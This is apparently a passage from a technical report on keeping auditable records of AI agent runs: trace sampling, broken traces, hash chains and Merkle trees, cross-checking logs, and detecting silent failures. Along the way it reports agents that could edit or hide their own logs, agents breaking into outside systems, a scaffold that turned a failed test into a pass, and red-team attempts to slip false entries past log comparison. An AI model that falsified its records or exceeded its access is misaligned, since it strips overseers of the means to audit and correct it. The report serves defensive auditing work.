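| Share of traces kept | 1 affected run | 10 affected runs | 50 affected runs | 300 affected runs |
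|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

If a shop keeps a random 1% of its traces, it will probably have none from a fault that affected fifty customers. The fault would have to affect about 300 runs for the shop to have a 95% chance of keeping at least one trace. Investigators often want to know what several failures have in common, and the chance of keeping at least two of the fifty traces is only 9%. Random sampling works for measuring average response times, because any thousand runs will do, but it is a bad way to keep evidence about a particular customer's refund.

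The formula also assumes that all the services keep or discard the same traces. If the scaffold, the order service and the payment service each kept 10% independently, all three parts of a trace would be kept in only one run in a thousand. The flag at the end of `traceparent` passes the first service's decision to the others, which prevents this problem if they follow it.

The simplest time to decide whether to keep a trace is at the start of the run (head sampling). Programs then never have to store the traces they discard, but very little information is available for the decision. For a model call, OpenTelemetry says the available fields should include the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, none of which indicates whether the run will go wrong.

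In tail sampling, the deployer waits until a run ends to decide whether to keep its trace, so the decision can depend on what happened. Suppose the shop handles 100,000 runs a day, 2,000 of them end in refunds, and 50 of those refunds are wrong. Head sampling at 1% keeps about 1,000 traces and has a 61% chance of missing every wrong refund. If the shop keeps every run that called `issue_refund` and 1% of the rest, it stores about 2,980 traces, including all 50 wrong refunds.

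A common rule is to keep every trace that contains an error, but the traces of the wrong refunds contained no errors, so this rule would treat them like traces of successful runs. For an agent, it makes more sense to keep the trace of every run that did something costly or hard to reverse, such as paying money, deleting files or sending email.

Tail sampling also has drawbacks. The collector has to hold every span until the run is over, which takes a lot of memory if agents work for hours, and a crash can lose whatever it is holding. It also has to gather the spans from every service before deciding whether to keep the run. Some spans may arrive too late for this. OpenClaw's documentation mentions spans recorded after their parent run has finished, and by then the collector may already have discarded the rest.

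OpenTelemetry advises running the upload hook regardless of the sampling decision, so a deployer could keep the text of every model call but only some of the span trees. If the hook saves the trace identifier with each text, an investigator could still put the model calls in order for a run whose trace was discarded, but would not have the durations or the spans from other services.

### Where the tree breaks

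Traces often break at background jobs. If the refund agent puts a payment in a queue for processing overnight, the request that started it will have ended by the time the job runs. The job joins the original trace only if the scaffold saved the trace's identifiers with it. In November 2026, Buildkite, a company whose software builds and tests code, began automatically passing the trace context from one build to any build it triggers; customers previously had to ask the support team to enable this (Sorcha, *Trace propagation across triggered builds*).

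Agents that start other programs have a similar problem, because running a command involves no web request and so no header to carry the identifiers. Claude Code can pass them in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. According to Anthropic, it gives `TRACEPARENT` to the shell commands it runs if the user has enabled the feature. An interactive Claude Code session ignores any `TRACEPARENT` it receives, but sessions started through the software kit or in non-interactive mode accept it. A main agent that opens an interactive session as a sub-agent will therefore produce two separate trees. In 2026, OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise this use of environment variables.

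When another company runs the tool, the deployer depends on that company's records. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. According to the documentation for the protocol's Python software, a server creates standard tool-call spans automatically, but they aren't recorded or exported unless its operator has installed software to do so. Apollo GraphQL's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes another tool server that doesn't export traces until someone configures it to. Even when a courier's server records its spans, they normally go to the courier's own store, so the shop sees only that its call took two seconds and succeeded. If the call carried the trace's identifiers, the shop can at least give the courier the exact trace identifier to look up.

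Gateways cover a different part of the run. They can record only the traffic that passes through them, as Wang acknowledges in a piece for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway. In the refund example, a gateway would miss the policy search if the scaffold searched its own files. Cloudflare's gateway can add its spans to the application's trace, but only if the application sends the identifiers in two Cloudflare-specific headers.

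The last break in a trace is at the model provider. Anthropic's trace export has two halves, one in the deployer's code and one on Anthropic's side. Digital Matters' comparison shows that tools Anthropic's software kit runs for the deployer appear only in the deployer's half, while tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, appear only in Anthropic's half. When both halves are switched on, their spans form a single trace. A deployer that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only the deployer's half.

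Neither half, as Digital Matters describes them, covers the filters a provider applies to a request or its choice of server. If this export had existed in August 2025, a request that Anthropic's routing fault sent to a misconfigured server would probably have looked like any other model call. The deployer could have ruled out its own search, tools and scaffold, but could not have told the provider's fault from an ordinary bad answer by the model. The most useful field would have been the response identifier, which the provider may be able to match to its own logs. OpenTelemetry recommends recording this identifier on every model call.

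## Protecting records from loss and alteration

A trace is useful as evidence only if it survives the incident unchanged, and most tracing tools do little to ensure that. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that could use cryptography to show that a stored trace had been changed.

### Who might lose or change a record

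Many losses are accidents. If the lamp shop's scaffold pays out $480 and crashes before writing its log entry, the log contains no record of the payment. A full disk has the same effect if the software ignores the failed write and lets the agent continue. Records can also disappear much later. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a firm that loses an hour of its approval log while moving to new storage. Nobody can then establish whether a person approved an email that the agent sent in that hour.

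Other changes are deliberate. An operator who would be held responsible for the refund could change 480 to 48, and an intruder could delete the entries that show how they got in. The agent may also be able to edit its own log, since many agents can run commands on the machine that stores their logs. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to hide what it did. They also mention recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Moving the log to another machine is therefore not enough if the agent can get into that machine too.

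A system can avoid losing records in a crash by writing each record before it acts. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system that can hold a payment until the record of the decision behind it is safely on disk. After a crash, the log may contain an approved refund that the shop never paid, but it will contain every refund the shop did pay, provided all payments go through the system. Janus may send the same refund again after a restart, and its proxy does not yet pass on the identifier that a payment service would need to recognise the repeat.

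Arslan killed the log-writing process 81,033 times over 72 hours of testing and found no damage to the log's integrity. But in a test of switching to a backup copy, Arslan killed the main process in the middle of writing, and the copy lacked one of 40 writes that the system had already confirmed.

With this design, a full disk stops the agent. Arslan points out that NovaFabric, by contrast, never lets recording hold up the agent. Stopping makes sense for refunds, but a shop might reasonably let order look-ups continue without a record.

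### Keeping the log out of reach

The first defence against deliberate changes is to write the log from outside the agent's environment, for example at a gateway that tool calls must pass through. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks and logs each call on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. In tests with two agent products whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. A deployer therefore also has to block any route that bypasses the gateway.

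The operating system's kernel, which handles every file access and starts every process, is harder to avoid. *AgentSight*, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), records kernel events together with the agent's traffic to and from the model. *Agent-Warden*, by Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), follows activity from one program to another through the files they share. In their test, this recovered a chain of events missing from the application's own trace. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent has not taken control of the kernel.

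The second defence is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes or deletions. This can conflict with a customer's request to delete personal data, so Kodathala erases the encrypted text of a message but keeps its row in the log.

The third defence is to use separate credentials, so that the account running the agent has no permission to write to the protected log or change its settings. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) enforced this in 84 test runs. The programs that wrote the protected log had their own database accounts, and the agent could reach the network only through a logging proxy. No attempt to connect by another route succeeded.

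None of this stops an operator who controls all the accounts. The fourth defence is a copy held by another party, which also protects against loss. The model provider may already have one. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and each matched their own log byte for byte.

### Hash chains

If someone does change a record, a hash chain can reveal it. A hash function turns any text into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and its designers intended that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each hash covers both the current record and the previous hash:

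h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and every record before it.

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic easy to check. Suppose H joins two three-digit numbers and takes the remainder after division by 991. The lamp shop logs refunds of $35, $480 and $20, and starts the chain at 100. The first hash is the remainder of 100035, which is 935. The second is the remainder of 935480, and so on. Someone later changes the 480 to 048:

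| Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 035 | 935 | 935 |
| 480, changed to 048 | 967 | 535 |
| 020 | 795 | 871 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at the second record. The editor could replace 967 with 535, but the third hash would then be wrong. If the editor replaces that too, the whole chain is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the old final value, 795, could detect the change. (Real logs need a real hash function, because it is easy to find another record with the same remainder.)

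A secret key makes this rewriting harder because nobody can compute a valid hash in a keyed chain without it. An intruder who can edit the file but lacks the key can't repair the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports 500 attempts to tamper with a keyed log of ten entries, including edits, deletions and reordering. The verifier detected all of them, but the deletions removed an entry from the middle, and none of the attempts cut entries off the end. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a shortened log looks like a complete log with fewer entries.

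### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

A chain is an awkward way to prove a single record. To show an auditor that one refund was in a log of a million entries, the shop may have to hand over much of the log. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing records in pairs. With four records, whose hashes are a, b, c and d, the tree looks like this:

```
              root = H(e ‖ f)
             /               \
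      e = H(a ‖ b)       f = H(c ‖ d)
       /      \           /      \
      a        b         c        d
```

Suppose the auditor already has the root, and the shop wants to prove that the third record is in the log. It supplies that record and two hashes, d and e. The auditor then:

1. hashes the record to get c;
2. joins c and d and hashes them to get f;
3. joins e and f, hashes them, and compares the result with the root.

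If they match, the record was in the log when the shop computed the root. The two supplied hashes are the inclusion proof. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. Twenty SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to read the other customers' records.

Merkle trees already protect much of the web. *Right to History* (2026) describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It also uses consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of a log contains all of an older version.

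### Why someone else must hold the latest hash

Hash chains and hash trees both need a trusted value to compare against. If the operator holds the only copy of the final hash or root, it can rewrite the log and compute a new hash or root to match. The shop should therefore regularly give the latest hash and the number of entries to someone it does not control.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what each layer adds by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last event because, in their design, only the following entry stores an event's hash. Adding Merkle trees revealed those changes too. Neither layer revealed a fork, in which someone writes two versions of the log with the same beginning and shows each to a different person. Each version is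 valid on its own, so the researchers could detect the fork only by comparing it with a root stored externally.

The outside party could be an auditor, a timestamping service or the operator of a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, but they consider this worthwhile mainly when the two sides of a dispute have not agreed on an intermediary beforehand. They estimate that recording one root per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 directly on Ethereum.

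If the shop logs one event per second and lodges a hash every 100 events, an intruder could have up to 100 seconds to rewrite the newest entries before the next hash is lodged. Lodging hashes more often shortens this gap but costs more. Lodging a hash also does not back up the records, so if the shop loses its only copy, it can prove that a log existed but cannot restore it.

### What an intact log cannot prove

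A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody changed an entry after a certain time, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's scaffold and making the scaffold write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A signature has the same weakness, because whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record.

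Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used scaffold, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the scaffold rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, Dai and colleagues found records that looked complete but were missing tool calls.

Zhao proves that sealing a log cannot rule out actions that were never recorded. Suppose an agent's log contains two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and never logged it. The log, its signatures and any lodged hashes would be identical in both cases, so nobody can use them to establish that every email had approval. An investigator can refute that claim, however, with one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete approval log that contains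 no approval for it.

### Comparing independent records

To find false or missing entries, an investigator needs a second record from a different source. Suppose the lamp shop's agent had logged the refund as $48 from the start. Its hash chain would be valid, but the payment service keeps its own log:

| Agent's log | Payment service's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| $35 | $35 | The records agree |
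| $48 | $480 | One record has the wrong amount |
| $20 | $20 | The records agree |
| No entry | $15 | The agent's log may be incomplete |

The investigator has to check each log against the other. Payments that appear only in the service's log may have been left out of the agent's log, and refunds that appear only in the agent's log may be made up. Entries are easier to match if both logs record the same identifier for each call, as in a trace.

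When two records disagree, investigators cannot always tell why. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a signed agent log lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Investigators could distinguish these cases if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

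Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding agents. They used logging outside the scaffold to record everything that passed to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They fixed the rules for comparison before the main test, in which the method caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. In a separate test, language models that read only the records did much worse. One flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records, but also 42% of unaltered ones.

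They also tried to defeat the method. A model that knew the rules could add a false entry undetected by repeating a genuine sentence from the record, and all 35 attempts worked. A one-line change stopped this in a second round of 50 attempts, though the stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one scaffold. In another test, the scaffold changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the record received the result, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The process log revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it held the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded. The method is promising, but the tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and nobody has shown how well it works on agents that run for days.

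A tool's own record is especially useful because the tool carries out the action. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it to a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it could forge a receipt without the service's key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) has the agent's own runtime create the receipts instead. These can expose errors in the model's output, such as a count of five search results when the tool returned three, but they don't protect against an operator who controls the runtime.

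The main obstacle to Figuera's scheme is adoption, since services currently have little reason to issue receipts. The scheme also fails if a service colludes with the operator. The receipts contain hashes of a call's inputs and outputs rather than the text, so an investigator still needs the shop's own copy to read what the agent asked for.

### What protection costs

The published measurements suggest that performance is a weak reason to leave logs unprotected:

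| System | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Hash chain, Merkle trees and lodged roots | Median 47.6 microseconds per event, against 20.3 for plain logging; 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
| Janus | A saved record before each controlled action | Median 5.39 milliseconds per step with one task at a time; 65.9 with 256 at once |
| AgentSight | Kernel and model-traffic records | 2.9% longer running time on average |
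| Agent-Warden | Kernel records of processes and files | 0.2% to 3.5% longer running time |
| Hearsay | A second log for comparison | At least 1.08 times the size of the original records; 2.78 times as stored |

These are prototypes, mostly tested by their own developers on one or two machines. The figure for Janus may be too low, because the virtual disk in that test could confirm a write before completing it. Even so, a few milliseconds are negligible compared with a model call that takes one or two seconds.

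Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Among established services from the large cloud providers, the closest Seyedkazemi Ardebili found to such a record is Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs requests to Amazon's cloud and can sign digests of those logs. The signatures don't cover the prompts and responses of an agent's run.

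## What teams record in practice and who holds the rest

A hash chain protects only what a team recorded. No published survey appears to have directly measured what teams log when they run AI systems, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions and from the logs themselves. This evidence suggests that records of agent runs often lack the model version, the instructions in effect or the human approvals, and that other parties hold much of the missing information.

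### What surveys of teams show

The best independent study is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, and based their main analysis on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. They focused on how teams build and evaluate agents, not on what teams log, but several of the answers matter for an investigator.

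Of the 20 interviewed teams, 17 used closed models, so part of the record of each run was probably on a provider's servers. Seventeen of the 20 also wrote their own agent code instead of using an outside framework, so they had to build or attach their own tracing, though 61% in the survey used a framework. In the survey, 59% of deployed systems used more than one model, and some interviewed teams kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken their agents. For these teams, a log that omits the model's name leaves doubt about which model acted. In 68% of systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, so human decisions are an ordinary part of a run and belong in its record.

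These percentages are rough because respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' networks, every question was optional, and only 22 people answered the one about the number of models.

Commercial surveys are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues cite one by Deloitte, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, in which only 21% of companies reported a mature governance model for autonomous agents. The companies graded themselves, and the maturity of a company's governance model may not match the quality of its logs. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) states, plausibly but without measurements, that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live outputs beyond error rates and response times.

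*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 110 open-source machine-learning applications. Logging statements were less common in these applications than in projects written in Java, C#, C or C++, but more common than in Android apps. A count of logging statements can't show whether anyone saved the text a model read.

### What real session records leave out

Actual logs are more informative. For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on GitHub's servers between May 2025 and September 2026. The sessions came from 40,565 popular public repositories (shared code projects), and nearly all used GitHub's Copilot agent. These records are good in many ways. Each session log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The logs also show what started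 99.9% of the sessions.

But the model is not recorded for 25.3% of sessions, or about 161,000. A project that suspected a new model had caused a series of bad code changes could not use the model field to check those sessions. The session record also often lacks the project's custom instruction file and the text that triggered the session. Both often appear somewhere in the log, but Richards and colleagues warn that they may be hard to extract reliably. Their tool-call figures imply that just under 2% of sessions have no log entries.

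GitHub also stores more than its documented interface returns. That interface omits the trigger and the link to the job that ran the agent, so the researchers used an undocumented one. A customer who used only the documented interface would have had less information.

GitHub is a single platform, and agents used elsewhere, such as a shop's refund agent, may keep better or worse records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports different gaps, with retries, approvals and handovers between agents often missing from logs or poorly represented in them. In one example, an agent reads customer records and tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the database query and the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or got around them.

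A missing log entry does not prove that nobody approved an action, as in Zhao's example of the lost approval log. Nian and colleagues suggest that software may need to mark the start and end of each stage so that an auditor can see whether an approval stage took place. This seems worth doing, since many of the systems in Pan's survey depend on human intervention.

Logs lack permissions for a different reason. Wang and colleagues, who compared 16 research designs for agent logging, point out that software can usually observe inputs and outputs as they pass, but someone has to deliberately attach permissions to an action. Without a record of permissions, the lamp shop might know that its agent paid $480 but not whether the agent exceeded its limit or a manager had raised the limit that morning.

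There are no comparable counts for retrieved documents or for a tool's state before and after an action. OpenTelemetry's defaults omit the documents, and the tool's state is often stored in another company's database. If the payment service had already refunded the broken lamp, a $48 payment that looked correct would be a mistake, and the agent's own log might not show it.

Even when a team has all the records, they may be spread across several places. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for monitoring company IT in which five agents each write a separate log, so tracing one request means joining the logs of every agent it reached.

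### How the evidence is divided

Much of the missing evidence does exist, but the deployer doesn't have it. For a typical agent built on a closed model, the division looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Raw reasoning traces, choice of server, safety-filter decisions | The deployer's business records and the final effect of an action |
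| Deployer | System prompt, customer records, scaffold logs, tool calls | The provider's internal decisions |
| Tool's owner | The payment, message or deletion itself, and the tool's state before and after | Why the agent acted, and sometimes that an agent acted at all |
| User | The conversation, any files they supplied, the permissions they granted | The instructions and tool calls behind the reply |

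Another party is involved when a business builds its agent on someone else's platform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, including HubSpot's Breeze, which lets a business assemble agents from templates. The platform provider can't anticipate every use, the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, and neither can fully see the other's part.

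The tool's owner may not know that an agent was involved. In the Index, only 7 of the 30 agents publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and 6 use the identification of an ordinary Chrome browser. If an agent places a wrong order, the shop's log may therefore look as if a person made the purchase. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets the website confirm where they came from.

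Users often see less of an agent's process than other parties do, but they sometimes have the only copy of its input. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that users of commercial hosted agents often see the final response but not the tool calls. Sidhu and colleagues point out that deployers may be unable to monitor the context that users supply. For example, if a user pastes in a contract that the deployer's system never stores and the agent misquotes a clause, only the user can show what the contract said.

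Ezell and colleagues add that users may be the only people who know which accounts they let an agent use, how they set up their browser, or which software libraries were on their computer. They suggest asking users to volunteer these details, in advance or when something goes wrong. An identifier can then connect a user's report to the company's records. For example, people who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs.

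The division is harder to manage when agents from several organisations work together. *HANSARD* (2026) argues that logging duties assume a single operator in control of its own records, but that in these systems no party holds the whole record and each party that writes part of it may also be a suspect. It describes attribution laundering, in which someone spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents. If any of five agents could have passed on a stolen file, removing one would not have stopped the transfer, so an investigator who tests them one at a time may conclude that none made a difference.

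Investigators can sometimes recover part of the record from the output itself. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that someone with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage. With four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. In a harsher test that removed every agent identifier, accuracy fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. The method has to be running before the incident, and it cannot show whether anyone approved an action.

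### Withheld reasoning traces

The reasoning trace is the most obvious piece of provider-held evidence that investigators lack. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed only summarised reasoning, without detailed tool traces. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, public information did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs.

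The researchers used public documents and correspondence with developers, up to the end of 2025, and did not test the products. Only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments. The counts describe what a product shows its users, which may differ from what a model provider returns to a deployer's software or keeps for itself, so they are a poor guide to any one provider's policy. But nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affect most of this market.

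A reasoning summary can omit the evidence needed to decide between two explanations. Suppose the lamp agent's summary is "Confirmed the damage and issued a refund." The full trace might mention the new instruction to refund damaged orders in full, or it might contain a mistaken calculation, and the summary is consistent with both. An investigator who has only the summary shouldn't conclude that the model never considered the instruction, because the summarizing software may have left it out.

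*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that rigorous audit logging is infeasible for anyone who can see only a closed model's inputs and outputs. This claim is too strong when the cause of an incident lies in the deployer's own software, but more convincing when it lies in the provider's systems. The paper calls on cloud providers to offer controlled interfaces that expose enough for an investigation without revealing how the model works. Until they do, a deployer can at least record whether each trace is complete, summarised or absent.

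### Why the gap persists

Storage costs and the default settings of tracing software explain part of the gap. Privacy is a more serious obstacle. In Pan's survey, 69% of deployed systems retrieved confidential or sensitive data, so a complete log of their context would create a second copy of that data. *Soei* (2026) reports that the session logs of coding agents may also contain secrets. Replacing names with codes only partly solves the problem. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

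Teams also have more urgent problems. When Pan and colleagues asked respondents to rank their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, which includes reliability and speed. Only 3%, one of the 29 people who answered, chose transparency and governance, which includes accountability. Dashboards reflect the same priorities. A team can see at once when responses slow down or spending doubles, but a missing approval field has no visible effect until someone needs it.

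Keeping records usable also takes ongoing work. *Soei* describes the session logs of tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as incomplete, specific to each vendor and liable to change format without notice. Records can seem to disappear after such a change, as they can when OpenTelemetry renames fields.

The hardest obstacle is that nobody knows in advance which question will matter, so a log may lack the fields needed to answer it. Nian and colleagues study rules that a computer could check against a log, such as "refunds above $100 need a manager's approval". The result of a check can be that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the matter is undecidable from the log. They prove that the result is always undecidable if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant record. A shop that logged a million refunds without recording approvals could not check this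 rule for any of them, and logging more refunds in the same way wouldn't help.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in assessing harm, since a team may not know beforehand which measurements will show how severe an incident was. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, though developers may do more internally than they publish. Many of the frameworks mention logs of prompts or of infrastructure changes, and about half describe a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA mention a way to monitor or trace AI output in other companies' products.

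### Why public incident databases cannot fill the gap

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, but they are a poor substitute for private logs. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, draw mainly on news reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that the entries in both lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools.

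Classifications built on such entries are necessarily coarse. Ezell's team cites a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups. The database gives the technical cause as "distributional bias", a mismatch in the data, but readers can't tell from the entry whether the problem came from the instructions given to the people who rated the model's answers. The team also describes two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. A broad classification could record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

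News coverage also determines which incidents appear in the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, acknowledges that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that journalists favour novel or emotional stories with measurable harm, so technical failures that hurt nobody tend to go unrecorded. Reports can take days to months to reach a database, and by then the context may be lost.

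Companies sometimes respond publicly to incidents, but a response doesn't necessarily mean they investigated. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 48 incidents with an official response in the AI Incident Database. It counted any statement that directly acknowledged the incident as a response, even if the statement didn't explain what happened or why.

The number of entries is hard to interpret too. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that it combines how much people use AI systems, how often each use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm:

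recorded incidents ≈ uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose people use a system a million times in a year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and the press reports 2% of the harms. The database gains two entries. The next year, people use the system three million times, one use in 20,000 causes harm, and the press reports 4% of the harms. The database gains six entries, although each use is half as likely to cause harm.

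Entries also vary widely in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The 2025 entries included individual tragedies, reports of safety tests, and composite entries such as one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The researchers reasonably treat such totals as a lower bound on harm, but an investigator would still need the conversation and the records behind it to find out why a chatbot gave a particular answer.

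## Noticing failures that raise no error

An investigation can begin only after somebody notices the failure. Failures that raise errors are quick to notice and easy to date. For example, OpenAI (2026) reported that its services rejected requests and failed logins between about 9:46 pm on 2 June and 12:01 am. Silent failures last much longer. The 22 that Wu documented went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and noticing a failure typically took ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it. Large companies also miss failures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware in July 2026 that its own agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

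### Five ways to notice

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Reports from users, ideally with a session identifier | Individual cases and a daily count | Errors that users don't notice or that benefit them |
| Automated grader | A sample of live runs and a list of criteria | A score or flag for each run | Errors that the transcript doesn't reveal |
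| Fixed test prompts | The same questions, sent repeatedly to the live system | A pass rate to compare with earlier ones | Conditions that the tests don't create |
| Output statistics | Measurements such as answer length, language or tool calls per run | A departure from the usual range | Wrong answers that look statistically ordinary |
| Checks on effects | Records of payments, orders or files from outside the agent | Actions that break a rule or don't match | Harm that leaves no such record, such as bad advice |

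Complaints are the easiest signal to collect, but a customer who receives $480 by mistake for one broken lamp has little reason to complain. Complaint counts can also be misleading. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million problem reports on Downdetector, a site where users report outages. Ookla counted a disruption whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily number of reports. Across four AI apps, such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, and Claude accounted for 39 of them. But Claude's median covers several months in which it received almost no reports, so part of the rise probably reflects its growing number of users. A fault that affects one user in a thousand probably wouldn't reach the threshold.

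A complaint is more useful if engineers can match it to a record. In October 2025, OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex, its coding agent, so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had run the model. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

### Why most of a grader's alarms can be false

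An automated grader is usually another language model that reads a run and judges it. Suppose a shop's agent handles 100,000 runs a day and 0.1% of them fail. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 2% of the good runs:

- 100 failed runs × 90% = 90 correct alarms
- 99,900 good runs × 2% = 1,998 false alarms
- 90 ÷ (90 + 1,998) = 4.3%

Only about 4% of the alarms are right, because good runs outnumber failures by almost a thousand to one. In general, if a share *p* of runs fail, and the grader flags a share *c* of failures and a share *f* of good runs, the share of correct alarms is

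pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

At three minutes per alarm, staff would need 104 hours a day to find 90 failures. For half the alarms to be correct, the grader could flag at most about 0.09% of good runs, which is hard to achieve when judging free text.

The grader's alarms are more likely to be correct where failures are more common. If 50 of the day's failures are among 2,000 refund runs, the grader raises 45 correct alarms and 39 false ones on those runs, so 54% of the alarms are correct.

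The total number of alarms can also show the shop that something has changed. If the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, the daily count goes from 2,088 to 2,880, though most of the alarms are still false. However, the count would rise by almost the same amount if the grader began to flag 2.8% of good runs instead of 2%, so somebody has to read a sample of the alarms to find out which happened.

Graders and simpler checks can also fail. Wu added a language model to review the previous day's output, and it found real problems, including a fabrication. It also had two bugs, one of which made it report a complete message as truncated. Another 67 checks in Wu's system ran empty code for months and passed every time. He discovered this when he broke something on purpose and the check for it still passed. He now tests every new check this way.

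### Test prompts and output statistics

Fixed test prompts have known good answers, so a fall in the pass rate points to a change in the system rather than in what customers ask. But the tests can miss a fault that affects few requests. If a provider sends 0.8% of requests to a faulty server, a tester needs 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching that server at least once, and even then it may return a correct answer.

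Small declines are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose an agent's success rate drops from 80% to 77% between two versions. A team needs about 2,900 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, or fewer if it compares both versions on the same tasks.

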